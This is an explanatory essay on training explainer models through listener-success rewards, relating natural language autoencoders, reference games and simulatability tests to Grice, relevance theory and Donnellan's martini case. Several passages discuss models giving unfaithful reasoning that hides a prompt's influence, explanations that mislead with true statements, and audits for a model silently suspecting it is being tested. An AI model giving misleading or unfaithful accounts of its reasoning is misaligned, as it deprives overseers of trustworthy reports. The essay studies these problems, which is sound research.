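# When explanations optimized for listener success drift away from literal truth

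## What does it mean to train an explainer on a listener's success?

An explainer is a model that writes a description of something, such as a photograph, the internal state of a neural network, or another model's decision. Developers can train one to imitate human-written descriptions, or they can train it on a listener's success, which requires no example texts. In the second method, the explainer sees a target and writes about it. A listener, who may be a person or another model, receives the text without knowing the target and has to act on it. If the action fits the target, the explainer earns a reward, and training makes it more likely to write similar texts.

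The reward depends on what the listener does. Nobody compares the text with the target, so a text can earn full reward without being true. How often this happens, and whether the reward encourages it, depends on details of the set-up that are easy to confuse.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, traces this arrangement to the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games. In these games, one player sees a state of the world and sends a signal, the other acts, and both gain when the act suits the state. Lewis argued that the meaning of such a signal is just the convention the two players settle into. When an explainer writes in English, its words already had meanings before the game began, but the reward alone gives the explainer no incentive to keep to them.

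Developers have good reasons to train this way all the same. A photograph has many correct captions, so a score for closeness to one reference caption penalises good alternatives, which is the complaint that *CapRL* (2025), a method for training captioners, starts from. With the internal state of a neural network the difficulty is worse, because nobody knows the right description and so nobody can write a reference. There is also an argument from usefulness. Suppose an explanation would have been equally likely whatever the right answer was. Then reading it can't improve anyone's guess at the answer. The essay *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* concludes from this that "a good explanation must be discriminative". (RSA is the Rational Speech Act model, in which speakers choose words by how a simulated listener would interpret them.)

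### Three forms of the reward

In the simplest form, a listener tries to pick out the picture that a speaker describes. *Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) uses two pictures. Both players see both pictures, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker writes a description, the listener chooses a picture, and both win if the choice is right. The wrong picture is called the distractor. In training, the outcome is converted to a score. *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind* (2023) gives the speaker +1 if the listener picks the target, −1 if it picks a wrong image, and a smaller penalty if it declines to choose. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (Luo, Price and colleagues, 2018) uses a graded score. A retrieval model rates how well a caption matches each image in a batch of 128,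 and the captioner is penalized unless the captioned image beats the best-matching wrong one by a set margin.

Andreas and Klein's speaker is given both the target and the distractor, so it can describe what distinguishes them. Luo and colleagues' captioner is given only the target image, so its caption has to distinguish that image from distractors it isn't shown. In both cases, how specific the description must be depends heavily on the distractors. "A dog" is often enough to identify an image among random photographs, but not among photographs of forty other dogs.

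With a rebuilding reward, the listener reconstructs the target from the text instead of picking it out of a line-up, and the reward measures how close the copy is to the original. *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026) describes captioning methods that do this by regenerating the image from its caption. The most discussed recent case is the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed it at the AI company Anthropic and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Its target is an activation, the vector of numbers that holds a language model's internal state at one layer and position. A model called the verbalizer writes a text $z$ about the activation $h$. A second model, the reconstructor, reads $z$ and outputs a vector $\hat h$. The verbalizer's reward is $-\|h-\hat h\|^2$, which is highest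 when the two vectors are equal.

Denamganaï stresses that no other activation appears in this formula, so training never requires a text to rule anything out. That is true of a single round, but over many rounds there is some indirect pressure towards specific texts. If the verbalizer wrote the same text for every activation, the reconstructor could do no better than output the average activation each time, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score as zero on their quality scale. To score higher, the verbalizer has to write different texts for different activations. The formula doesn't require these texts to be true or even readable, since, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, nothing in the objective ties a text's meaning to the activation's content.

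In the third form, the listener predicts a model's output, which suits cases where the model's behaviour is what needs explaining. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) describes an exchange between a classifier, an explainer and a layperson. The explainer passes on a few words from the input, the layperson guesses the classifier's output, and success is measured as the fraction of guesses that match. Guesses are compared with the classifier's output even when that output is wrong, so a good explanation of a mistaken classifier leads the layperson to make the same mistake.

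A harder version changes the input. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where the listener predicts the output on the input being explained, from counterfactual simulation, where the listener sees the original input, output and explanation and predicts the output on an altered input. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses the counterfactual version to train the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Suppose a prompt includes the remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X, and the model answers X. A separate simulator model reads the reasoning and has to predict the model's answer to the same question without the remark. If the remark influenced the answer and the model's reasoning includes that influence, the simulator can predict correctly.

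The listener here chooses among possible answers rather than things the text might be describing, so there are no distractors in the line-up sense. But the listener usually sees the question as well as the explanation, and may guess well from the question alone. Hase and Potts therefore run the listener a second time without the explanation, and give extra weight to cases where the explanation changed the result.

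*CapRL* is hard to place among these. Its listener, a language model that cannot see images, reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the picture. The reward depends on whether those answers match facts about the picture, so it comes closer to a check on truth than the other rewards do, but only for the facts the questions cover.

### Who the listener is

Luo and colleagues use a retrieval model trained on human captions as the listener, and keep it fixed while the captioner trains. They offer it as a proxy for human readers, whose feedback would be ideal but is slow and costly to collect. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) also trains its speakers against fixed listeners, and Hase and Potts prompt an existing language model to act as the listener. A fixed listener keeps roughly the word meanings it started with,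 but it also keeps its blind spots. Andreas and Klein warned that a speaker optimised against an imperfect listener might find sentences that produce the right response but no longer resemble human language.

*Cooperative image captioning* (Vered, Oren and colleagues, 2019) trains the speaker and listener together. Because both can adapt, "red" may come to mean blue if that works for the pair. The verbalizer and reconstructor of a natural language autoencoder also learn together. Both methods add a term to the training objective that keeps the text close to ordinary writing.

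Human listeners are rarer in training because they cost more. Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024) use them in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*. Their speaker model describes the position of one of three balls in a room to a person who sees the room from another angle, and it learns partly from which ball the person clicks on. People rely on the ordinary meanings of words, which is a safeguard. But the reward still depends on the click, so a description with a wrong word counts as a success if the person finds the right ball anyway.

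### Four properties that can come apart

A description is literally true if its words, in their ordinary meaning, are true of the thing described. "This is a picture" is literally true of every picture. Denamganaï points out that anything that follows from a true statement is also true, so the true statements about an activation always include empty ones such as "the model is processing text". An explainer rewarded only for truth could earn the reward with these empty statements.

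Informativeness is how far a description narrows down the possibilities. Denamganaï measures it as $I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$, where $\mu(c)$ is the share of all activations that the statement $c$ is true of. A statement true of every activation scores 0, and one true of a thousandth of them scores about 10 bits, using base-2 logarithms. The scores of independent claims add up. The formula doesn't refer to the particular activation being described, so "The user is called James" gets the same high score even when the user is called Maria. Truth has to be a separate condition, which is why Denamganaï says the explainer should choose the most informative of the true statements.

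A description is distinctive if it lets a reader tell the target from the other candidates, so distinctiveness, which Luo and colleagues call discriminability, depends on what those candidates are. Andreas and Klein give the example of a picture of an owl that wears a hat and sits in a tree. Both facts make true captions, but the tree distinguishes this picture from its distractor, so only the caption about the tree is likely to lead a listener to the right picture. The hat caption is informative because owls in hats are rare among pictures in general, but it is close to useless in this pairing.

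A distinctive description can also be false. If an orange mug is beside a blue one and a green one, most people asked for "the red mug" will reach for the orange one. Captioning systems can produce such descriptions unprompted. *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017) labels one of its machine-written captions as more discriminative than the standard caption but inaccurate for its image.

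Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, call an explanation of a model faithful when the role it attributes to an internal state is the role that state actually plays in producing the output. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, define faithfulness more broadly as how well an explanation captures the model's true decision-making process. An explanation can be unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true of the world. For example, if the model that answered X because of the professor lists sound facts in favour of X without mentioning the professor, a fact-checker would find no errors, but a reader would be mistaken about why the model gave that answer.

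Some researchers use "faithful" differently. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. This is a workable test, but as a definition it would make faithfulness a kind of listener success, and nobody could then ask whether rewarding listener success produces faithfulness.

### Why a successful falsehood matters

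This matters mostly because people use explanations for purposes other than the task that trained them. Anthropic, for example, used natural language autoencoders in its audit of the model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, partly to look for signs that the model suspected a test without mentioning it. The autoencoders' explanations are trained to help rebuild a vector, but an auditor wants to know whether the model actually suspects a test. Šekrst and Geld describe this as a move from explanation to testimony, and they worry about regulators who would treat such a text as evidence of what a model thinks, or its absence as clearing the model.

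The technical paper warns that the texts can contain false claims, but the public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which encourages readers to treat them as testimony. A good training score does not protect readers from false claims, although *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) observes that reconstruction quality is now used to test an explanation's faithfulness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that a readable and persuasive explanation can misrepresent the model's decision process and leave users with unfounded confidence.

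### Favoured, or merely unpunished?

A false claim can get into a successful explanation in two quite different ways. Šekrst and Geld illustrate one of them with a two-clause explanation. The first clause lists words that trigger the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second interprets the state as a decision by the model to soften bad news. If the first clause is enough for the reconstructor to locate the activation, the second is, as they put it, "riding free". Deleting the second clause would leave the reward unchanged. So would replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, provided the new wording didn't shift the reconstruction.

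A false claim can also help. Suppose the line-up now holds two orange mugs, and the target is the redder of them. A listener who hears "the orange mug" has to guess, because it is true of both, but one who hears "the red mug" picks the target, even though neither mug is red. The false description therefore earns more reward than the plain true one, but not more than "the redder of the two orange mugs", which is true and works at least as well. So whether the explainer gains by saying something false depends partly on which true descriptions it can find, and on whether anything in its training discourages longer ones.

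One can tell the cases apart by holding the rest of the text fixed and comparing the reward when the false claim is kept, deleted, or replaced with a true one. The false claim can lower the reward in each form of training. In a line-up, this happens when the claim fits a distractor, such as a mug that really is red. In rebuilding, it happens when the claim makes the copy less like the original, and in prediction, when someone tests an input on which the claim leads to the wrong forecast.

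The effect of training should depend on whether false claims help the listener succeed or simply don't affect it. If they help, more training ought to produce more of them, and a more skilful explainer may be less truthful. If they have no effect, the reward neither encourages nor discourages them. They come from habits the explainer had before training, and a small penalty from another source might be enough to remove them. Finding falsehoods in a trained explainer's output is therefore not enough to show whether the reward favours false claims or only fails to penalise them.

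## How do the demands to be informative and to be truthful conflict in conversation?

Whenever people talk, they face a version of the explainer's problem: they want the listener to end up with the right idea, and they have to find words that are both true and useful. The best-known account of how speakers manage this is the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice observes that a conversation is usually a joint effort with some accepted purpose, however loose, so participants can expect each other to contribute what that purpose requires at each point. He calls this expectation the Cooperative Principle and groups the more specific rules, or maxims, under four headings.

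- **Quality:** try to make your contribution true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- **Quantity:** be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly.

Grice thinks similar expectations govern any cooperative work. Under Quantity, a helper should hand exactly four screws to a mechanic who needs four. Under Quality, a helper shouldn't pass salt to a cook who needs sugar. Grice is less sure about the rule against saying too much, since extra information may only waste time. But it can also mislead, because listeners tend to assume there was some point in providing it.

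The maxim of Quality has a special status. Grice remarks that a long-winded speaker deserves milder criticism than one who says something they believe to be false. He even wonders whether the rule against saying what one believes to be false belongs on the list, since the other maxims may apply only once a speaker respects it. He keeps it because it helps to produce implied meanings in much the same way as the others.

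A reward for listener success has counterparts to Quantity and Relation, but none to Quality. (The Rational Speech Act model later gave some of these maxims a probabilistic form.)

Grice illustrates a clash between maxims with two people planning a holiday in France. One wants to visit a friend on the way and asks where the friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." Both know this is less than the questioner needs. Grice explains that the speaker couldn't be more specific without saying something they lacked adequate evidence for, so they give a less informative answer. The questioner also learns that the speaker doesn't know the town.

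Listener success can favour a more specific answer than the speaker's evidence supports. Suppose the speaker thinks there is a 40% chance that the friend lives in Nice, and the questioner must now name the town. After "somewhere in the South of France", the questioner might have to guess among ten towns and be right one time in ten. After "in Nice", the questioner is right four times in ten. If only the questioner's success is rewarded, "in Nice" is the better answer, although it breaks the maxim against saying things without adequate evidence. "Perhaps in Nice" would be honest and work equally well, but this reward gives the speaker no reason to add "perhaps".

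### From "some" to "not all"

The questioner's conclusion that the speaker doesn't know which town is an implicature, Grice's term for something a speaker conveys without saying it. Grice uses "say" narrowly, for content close to the conventional meaning of the words. Listeners work out an implicature from what is said by asking what the speaker must believe to be cooperating.

Take a teacher whose colleague asks whether all the students passed an exam. The teacher answers, "Some of the students passed." The colleague can reason as follows:

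1. The teacher said that at least some students passed. Those words would still be true if all of them had.
2. "All of the students passed" would have been more informative, no longer, and a direct answer to the question. If it was true, Quantity called for it.
3. Nothing suggests that the teacher has stopped cooperating, so there must be a reason for choosing the weaker statement.
4. The teacher marked the papers and knows the results. The likely reason is Quality: the teacher believes that the stronger statement is false.
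5. The teacher can expect a colleague to work this out and has done nothing to prevent it. The teacher has therefore conveyed that not all the students passed.

In a lecture that uses a similar exam example, Katsos (2017) lists three assumptions behind these inferences: cooperation, knowledge and relevance. If the teacher has marked only half the papers, step 4 fails, and the colleague can conclude only that the teacher doesn't know whether everyone passed. A speaker can also cancel the implicature by adding "in fact, all of them did", or state it explicitly without sounding redundant, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example "Some athletes smoke, but not all do".

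Linguists disagree about whether Grice's reasoning explains why "some" suggests "not all". Van Tiel's *Approaches to scalar inferences* surveys a rival view on which an unpronounced grammatical element adds "not all" to the sentence's literal meaning. The dispute affects what counts as literally true. If all the students passed, the teacher's answer is true but misleading on Grice's account, while on the grammatical account it has a reading on which it is false.

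### Misleading with true statements

Grice points out that what a speaker says may be true while what the speaker implicates is false. In an example from *Logic and Conversation*, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy, and praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more than this, and must know that the readers want more, so they conclude that the pupil is no good at philosophy. If the pupil is in fact gifted, what the letter implies is false even though every sentence in it is true.

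Explanations of models can mislead in the same way. For example, a lender's model might add up points and approve any application scoring zero or more. One applicant gains 10 points for income, loses 4 for a short credit history, and loses 30 for living in a particular postcode. The total is −24, so the model rejects the application. The applicant asks why, and an explainer answers, "Your short credit history counted against you."

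The explanation is true of both the applicant and the model, which did deduct 4 points for credit history. But the applicant will probably reason like the teacher's colleague. The explainer has access to the model and was asked why it rejected the application, so a cooperative explainer would have mentioned anything that mattered more. The applicant would then conclude that credit history was decisive, which is false. Without that deduction, the total would be −20 and the model would still reject the application, whereas without the deduction for the postcode, the total would be +6 and the model would approve it. The applicant may spend two years building up a credit history and be rejected again.

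A true detail can also mislead if it played no part in the decision. If the explainer adds that the applicant applied by phone, the applicant may wonder why this was mentioned and suspect that the model penalises phone applications.

Grice's definition of implicature requires a speaker who expects the listener to work out the implied message, and a trained explainer may have no such expectation. The applicant still makes the mistake because they presume the explainer is cooperating.

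A fact-checker would miss this fault, as with the model that left out the professor's remark. Forward simulation wouldn't reveal it either, since the listener would correctly predict a rejection. Counterfactual simulation could reveal it if somebody tests the right change. Asked about the same applicant with a long credit history, the listener will probably expect an approval and be wrong. This is a failure of Quantity, which the explainer could have avoided by mentioning the postcode.

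### Relevance instead of literal truth

Grice assumes that listeners expect speakers to say true things. Wilson and Sperber (2002) disagree in *Truthfulness and Relevance*, arguing that listeners expect relevance instead. They define a remark as more relevant the more worthwhile conclusions a listener can draw from it and the less effort it takes to draw them. Unger and Buschmeier (2025) explain in *Conversational Implicatures* that, according to this theory, listeners start with the interpretation that comes to mind most easily and stop at the first one that gives them enough of what they expected from the remark.

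As evidence, Wilson and Sperber point out that people constantly say things that aren't strictly true, and nobody minds. For example, two unfit friends are discussing where to go on a cycling holiday, and one recommends the Netherlands by saying "Holland is flat." This is strictly false because Holland has some slopes, but the other friend correctly concludes that the cycling won't be too demanding. The sentence also implies that there are no hills at all, but someone planning a cycling holiday is unlikely to draw that conclusion.

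Grice's scheme has no obvious place for such remarks. They aren't lies, since the speaker doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Nor are they like metaphor or irony, where the falsehood is so blatant that the listener looks for another meaning, because listeners rarely notice that a loose remark is false at all. David Lewis's solution was to say that such sentences are "true enough" by a standard of precision that varies with the conversation. Wilson and Sperber raise two objections:

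- Someone who hears that a lecture starts at five won't mind if it starts at ten past, but will feel misled if it started at ten to. A standard that allowed ten minutes' leeway would allow it in both directions.
- A person with a cold who asks for a Kleenex will accept another brand of tissue. But another brand isn't a Kleenex by some lower standard of precision, since there is no scale that runs from one to the other.

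Wilson and Sperber's theory still requires truth, but of the conclusions a listener draws, not of the sentence. Grice may have moved this way too. Wilson and Sperber quote his remark, made twenty years after the original lectures, that false information isn't an inferior kind of information because it isn't information at all. They note that by then he seems to have had in mind the speaker's whole contribution, including what the speaker implies.

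Relevance theory is about as close as the philosophy of language comes to a defence of training on listener success, since both measure a text by what the listener gets out of it. But relevance theory requires every conclusion the listener is entitled to draw to be true, whereas a training reward depends only on whether the listener reaches the right conclusion for the task. Wilson and Sperber observe that "the lecture starts at five" is good enough for a student but not for a radio technician who has to broadcast the lecture live. An explainer trained on listeners like the student may later be read by people who, like the technician, need more precision.

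### Telling the time

In *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002) tested this view by asking strangers in France for the time. Someone whose watch shows 3:08 will often answer "3:10", and the researchers wanted to know whether people do this for the listener's benefit.

The experimenters estimated how many people rounded without looking at anyone's watch. One minute in five is a multiple of five, so if nobody rounded, 20% of the answers would be multiples of five. If the actual percentage is $P$, the estimated share of people who round is $(P-20)/80$.

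People might round the time merely out of laziness, because many watch dials mark only every fifth minute. The first experiment therefore compared 52 male science students who wore analogue watches with 40 who wore digital ones. Someone with a digital watch can read out the display, so rounding takes extra effort. An estimated 97% of the analogue group rounded, but so did 57% of the digital group.

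People might also round the time out of caution, because they don't trust their watches to the minute. In the second experiment, an experimenter approached 91 people with analogue watches in a shopping centre in Lille. Half were simply asked the time. With the others, the experimenter held a watch and explained that it was going wrong before asking. When simply asked, 94% rounded, compared with 49% when the experimenter seemed to be setting a watch. Caution and laziness could explain the 49%, but not why so many more people rounded when precision was useless.

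In the third experiment, experimenters asked 142 people in the Luxembourg Gardens in Paris for the time and mentioned an appointment on the hour or half hour. An error of two minutes can matter more when the appointment is close. Among people whose answer was 16 to 30 minutes before the appointment, 97% rounded, compared with 75% in the last 14 minutes. The final groups contained only 40 and 59 people, so these percentages are rough, but the difference is statistically significant, and the experimenters didn't know the prediction.

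Van der Henst and colleagues conclude that relevance matters more than strict truthfulness in ordinary conversation. The second and third experiments are good evidence that speakers adjust their precision to the listener's needs. The 57% figure from the first is harder to interpret because nobody gave people with digital watches a reason to be exact, so some may have rounded out of habit. All three experiments also measured what speakers said, not what listeners took them to mean.

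A follower of Grice can argue that a speaker who says "3:10" at 3:08 has said nothing false if everyone understands it as "about 3:10". Krifka's *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* explains how listeners could arrive at this understanding. Krifka's version of Quality requires only that the true value fall within the range that the number stands for. When a speaker says "thirty-eight", listeners can infer that the number is exact, because a speaker who meant "about thirty-eight" could have said "forty", which is shorter and would have served just as well. "Forty" could be either exact or approximate, but the approximate reading is the safer guess because it covers many more possible values. The same reasoning explains why a Swiss road sign that announces a stop sign in 103 metres looks absurdly precise.

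Whether listeners actually reason like this is less certain. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, showed people a statement such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl", then told them there were really 33. When asked whether such a statement was a reasonable description, 420 people were more lenient about round numbers than about numbers like 32. But when another 420 were asked whether the speaker was right, only 15% accepted a number that was off by three, with little difference between round and other numbers.

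So people know that speakers round, yet they mostly interpret round numbers as exact. This weakens the reply to Van der Henst and colleagues but doesn't refute it, because the study used counted objects and gave no reason for wanting the number. Katzir and Ariel note that people are more tolerant of rounding in measurements, which clock times resemble.

### Untruth without deception

The two sides disagree about whether "3:10" is false at 3:08, but they agree that it needn't mislead anyone. Recent formal work separates these questions. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, distinguish a speaker's honesty from the truth of the statement. They use Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which interrogators want to know where a prisoner's comrade is hiding. The prisoner believes the comrade is at a family house but sends them to the cemetery,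 where the comrade happens to be. The prisoner's statement is dishonest but true, and it leaves the interrogators better informed.

Building on work by the economist Joel Sobel, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, distinguish the truth of a statement from the belief it produces. They define a lie as a message that departs from what the shared language prescribes, and say a message deceives when it leaves the receiver with a belief that differs from the sender's. Suppose all sellers of used cars add 10 points when they rate a car's condition, and all buyers know it. A seller who rates a 70-point car at 80 has said something untrue, but buyers subtract 10 and arrive at the correct rating. If a newcomer truthfully rates a car at 70, buyers will believe it deserves 60.

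In their model, the sender chooses a report $r$ to maximise

$$P(r)-\frac{c}{2}(r-s-x)^2-\frac{e}{2}\big(P(r)-E(\theta\mid s)\big)^2.$$

Here $\theta$ is the true value of something, $s$ is the sender's private evidence about it, and $P(r)$ is the receiver's estimate after reading the report. The literally correct report is $s+x$, where $x$ is a distortion caused by the limits of the language. The sender's utility rises with the receiver's estimate. It falls, with weight $c$, when the report departs from the literally correct one, and, with weight $e$, when the receiver's estimate differs from the sender's own, $E(\theta\mid s)$.

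Bertomeu and Cheynel find that a higher penalty for lying reduces exaggeration but makes senders pass on more of the distortion $x$, so receivers learn less. They also find that a higher penalty for deception makes reports more informative but more exaggerated, though receivers can predict the exaggeration and allow for it.

The exaggeration comes from the first term, the sender's gain from a high estimate. An explainer rewarded only for listener success has no such incentive, and without that term the average exaggeration in the model falls to zero. But even when the sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender still departs from the literal truth to cancel out part of the distortion, because a literally correct report would give the receiver a worse estimate. These departures help the receiver because receivers in the model know how senders choose their reports, which people who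 read a trained explainer's text usually don't.

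## Can a false description pick out the right thing?

A false description can lead a listener to the right thing even when neither person realises that it is false. In "Reference and Definite Descriptions" (1966), the philosopher Keith Donnellan imagines a guest at a party who sees a man with a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains water, but the listener can still tell who the question is about and answer it. In the version in the profile *Keith Donnellan*, almost everyone else is drinking beer, so the false description distinguishes the man from the other guests just as well as a true one would.

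Donnellan calls this a referential use of the description. The guest has a particular man in mind and needs words that direct the listener to him. "The man in the corner" would have worked as well. In an attributive use, the speaker wants to talk about whoever fits the description. Suppose the head of a teetotallers' society hears that somebody at its party is drinking a martini, and asks the same question. The head has no particular man in mind, so if every glass contains water, the question isn't about anybody.

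Donnellan argued against Bertrand Russell. In Russell's analysis, "The man drinking a martini is a lawyer" means that exactly one man is drinking a martini and that he is a lawyer, so the sentence is false if all the men are drinking water. Donnellan thought that a speaker who uses the description referentially has still said something true about the man in the corner, if that man is a lawyer.

### Kripke's reply

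Saul Kripke replied in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977) that what a speaker refers to can differ from what the speaker's words refer to. Grice drew a similar distinction between what speakers convey and what they say. In an example discussed in the lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan*, someone tells an accomplice that the police are around the corner to convey that the two of them should leave.

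Kripke defines the speaker's referent as the thing that the speaker wants to talk about and believes the words fit. The semantic referent is whatever the words actually fit. At the party, the speaker's referent is the man with the glass of water. If nobody is drinking a martini, the description has no semantic referent. If a dentist in the kitchen is drinking the only martini, the semantic referent is the dentist, whom the guest has never seen.

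To show that this gap isn't specific to descriptions, Kripke describes two people who see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other says he is raking the leaves. They are talking about Smith, but nobody would conclude that "Jones" is ambiguous and sometimes names Smith. Kripke also imagines a community that has agreed to use descriptions exactly as Russell said. Its members would sometimes be wrong about what is in a glass, and they would still understand one another. The martini case could therefore arise in a language where Russell's analysis is correct, so it can't refute that analysis. Kripke calls the paper's conclusions methodological and doesn't claim to have shown that Russell was right about English.

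Suppose the water drinker is a lawyer and the dentist has the only martini. According to Donnellan, a guest who says "The man drinking a martini is a lawyer" has said something true about the lawyer. If Russell's analysis is right, the guest meant something true but the sentence is false, because the only martini drinker is a dentist. Neither view makes "drinking a martini" true of a man who is drinking water. An explainer's text is often only a description, such as the caption "a man drinking a martini". The two views then have little to disagree about, because the caption is false even if it reliably leads people to the right man.

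Leth (2020), in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, objects that Kripke's distinction plays no part in real exchanges, because hearers are only concerned with what the speaker is referring to. That is a fair description of a listener in a reference game, whose only job is to find the target. But a listener can also use a description as information about the person, and for that purpose it needs to be true. For example, the host might overhear the question about the martini and take away the man's car keys.

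### An algorithm that considers only true properties

Early work on programs that refer to things left no room for martini cases. Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, define a distinguishing description as a set of properties that meets two conditions:

1. Every property in the set is true of the target.
2. For each distractor, at least one property in the set is false of it.

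They add that the hearer must know, or be able to see easily, that both conditions hold.

There may be many such sets, and finding the shortest can be slow. With 20 known properties and a shortest description that needs four of them, a program that tries every combination may have to check more than 6,000. Dale and Reiter's Incremental Algorithm avoids this search. It goes through the target's attributes in a fixed order of preference and keeps each one that rules out at least one remaining distractor. It stops when no distractors are left, and it never removes an attribute it has kept.

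For example, suppose the target is a white bird, the distractors are a black cup and a white cup, and the program considers colour before type.

1. The target's colour is white. That rules out the black cup, so the algorithm keeps "white".
2. The target's type is bird. That rules out the white cup, so the algorithm keeps "bird".
3. No distractors remain, and the result is "the white bird".

"The bird" would have been enough, since neither cup is a bird, but by the time the algorithm reaches "bird" it has already committed to "white". If it had considered type first, it would have produced "the bird".

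The order of attributes affects the description's length but can't make it false, because the algorithm selects only properties that its database lists as true of the target. Dale and Reiter note that any distinguishing description automatically satisfies Grice's maxim of Quality. The program could call a water drinker "the man drinking a martini" only if its database was wrong, just as the guest at the party said it because of a false belief.

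A speaker may instead know that the glass contains water and that the listener thinks it contains a martini. If all that matters is whether the listener identifies the man, "the man drinking a martini" works as well as "the man holding a martini glass". Dale and Reiter's program would never consider the first description. It consults a model of the hearer only to skip true properties that the hearer couldn't recognise, such as a dog's breed, and has no way to add a false property that the hearer believes. A reward for listener success keeps something like the requirement that the hearer recognise the property, but drops the requirement that the property be true.

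### Saying more than is needed

Dale and Reiter designed their algorithm to produce unnecessary words because people do. In the experiments they reviewed, people who had to identify a white bird next to a black cup and a white cup generally called it "the white bird". Eye-tracking experiments by Thomas Pechmann, published in 1989, suggest one reason. Speakers began talking before they had finished looking at the other objects, so they could say "white" to exclude the black cup and only then notice that "bird" excluded both cups.

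Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira studied both speakers and listeners in 2006. Their speakers included unneeded detail in almost a third of descriptions. In a second experiment, people judged the over-detailed descriptions no worse than concise ones. In a third, listeners' eye movements suggested that the extra detail had briefly confused them.

Speakers may also add words to help the listener. Dale and Reiter suggest that colour might be easier to spot than type, so "white" could speed up the search for the bird even though it isn't logically necessary. Degen and colleagues later developed a probabilistic model of why redundant words can be useful. Alternatively, speakers may have a habit of giving colour and type together. All such experiments call for caution because people shown a few objects that differ in colour may assume they are supposed to mention colour, a point Dale and Reiter credit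 to Merrill Garrett.

An unneeded detail can make listeners look for a reason it was included, as with the applicant who had applied by phone. But because people add unnecessary words so often, Dale and Reiter conclude that listeners don't always draw such inferences.

In all these cases, people say more than they need to, but what they say is true. The bird, for example, really is white. At most, over-specification shows that speakers will use a few extra words to give a description that is easy to produce or easy to use. It doesn't show whether they would also give a less accurate description for the same reasons.

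### The ice skater

People come closer to literal falsehood when the target has no ordinary name. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied this with tangrams, abstract silhouettes made from a few geometric pieces. *TRACE* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A director and a matcher have the same figures in different orders, and the director describes one figure at a time for the matcher to identify.

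Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs established this method in a 1986 experiment in which eight pairs of students worked through 12 figures six times. The directors used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the last. One director first said that a figure looked like a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater".

Taken literally, "the ice skater" is false of a black paper shape. But the first description was a true comparison, since the figure looks somewhat like a skater. The later name shortens that comparison, and both people know this because they were present for the longer version. Nobody in the experiment ends up believing that the shape is a skater. Many descriptions also mix the figurative with the literal. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*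 (2026) gives the example "lady facing right, diamond head". There is no lady, but a matcher can check the direction and the shape of the head.

A name like "the ice skater" seems to keep describing a figure after partners have settled on it, rather than becoming an arbitrary label that is neither true nor false of the figure. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of people worked out names for one set of tangrams and became more accurate, briefer and faster with them than with a control set. The pairs also described similar-looking tangrams that they had never discussed, and their agreement about the first set carried over to these. Arbitrary labels should not have helped with new figures, so the result suggests that partners had come to agree on a way of seeing the shapes, and that the names still conveyed something about how the figures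 looked.

Experimenters can more easily test how much the names depend on shared history when they control the listener's memory. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025), people and models that process images and text took the matcher's role and read descriptions from human games. Without relevant earlier rounds, the models did better than chance but substantially worse than the people. When the models were given those rounds, their accuracy rose sharply. So some of what makes the names work may be common to many speakers, but the models, at least, relied heavily on the history of the particular conversation.

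In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, Wang, Li and colleagues gave seven vision-language models recordings of pairs who had invented names together during an object-matching task. The models had difficulty following what the names referred to. Human outsiders may do better, but the result suggests why treating tangram names as a precedent for trained explainers is risky. The director and matcher can discount the literal meaning of "ice skater" because they know how the name arose, but readers of an explainer's text seldom know where its descriptions came from.

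### Do people knowingly use false descriptions?

The guest in the martini case has made an honest mistake, but Donnellan also has an example in which nobody is mistaken. A usurper sits on the throne, and everyone at court, visitors included, knows that he isn't the rightful king. A visitor can still ask the servants, "Is the king busy?", and they will understand. Kripke's definition of a speaker's referent doesn't cover this case, because it requires the speaker to believe that the words fit.

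The usurper example is a better parallel than the martini for an explainer that learns to say whatever works. But a philosopher invented it, so it doesn't show how often people speak this way. The visitor also has an unusual reason to avoid the true description, because calling the man "the usurper" would identify him but might be dangerous.

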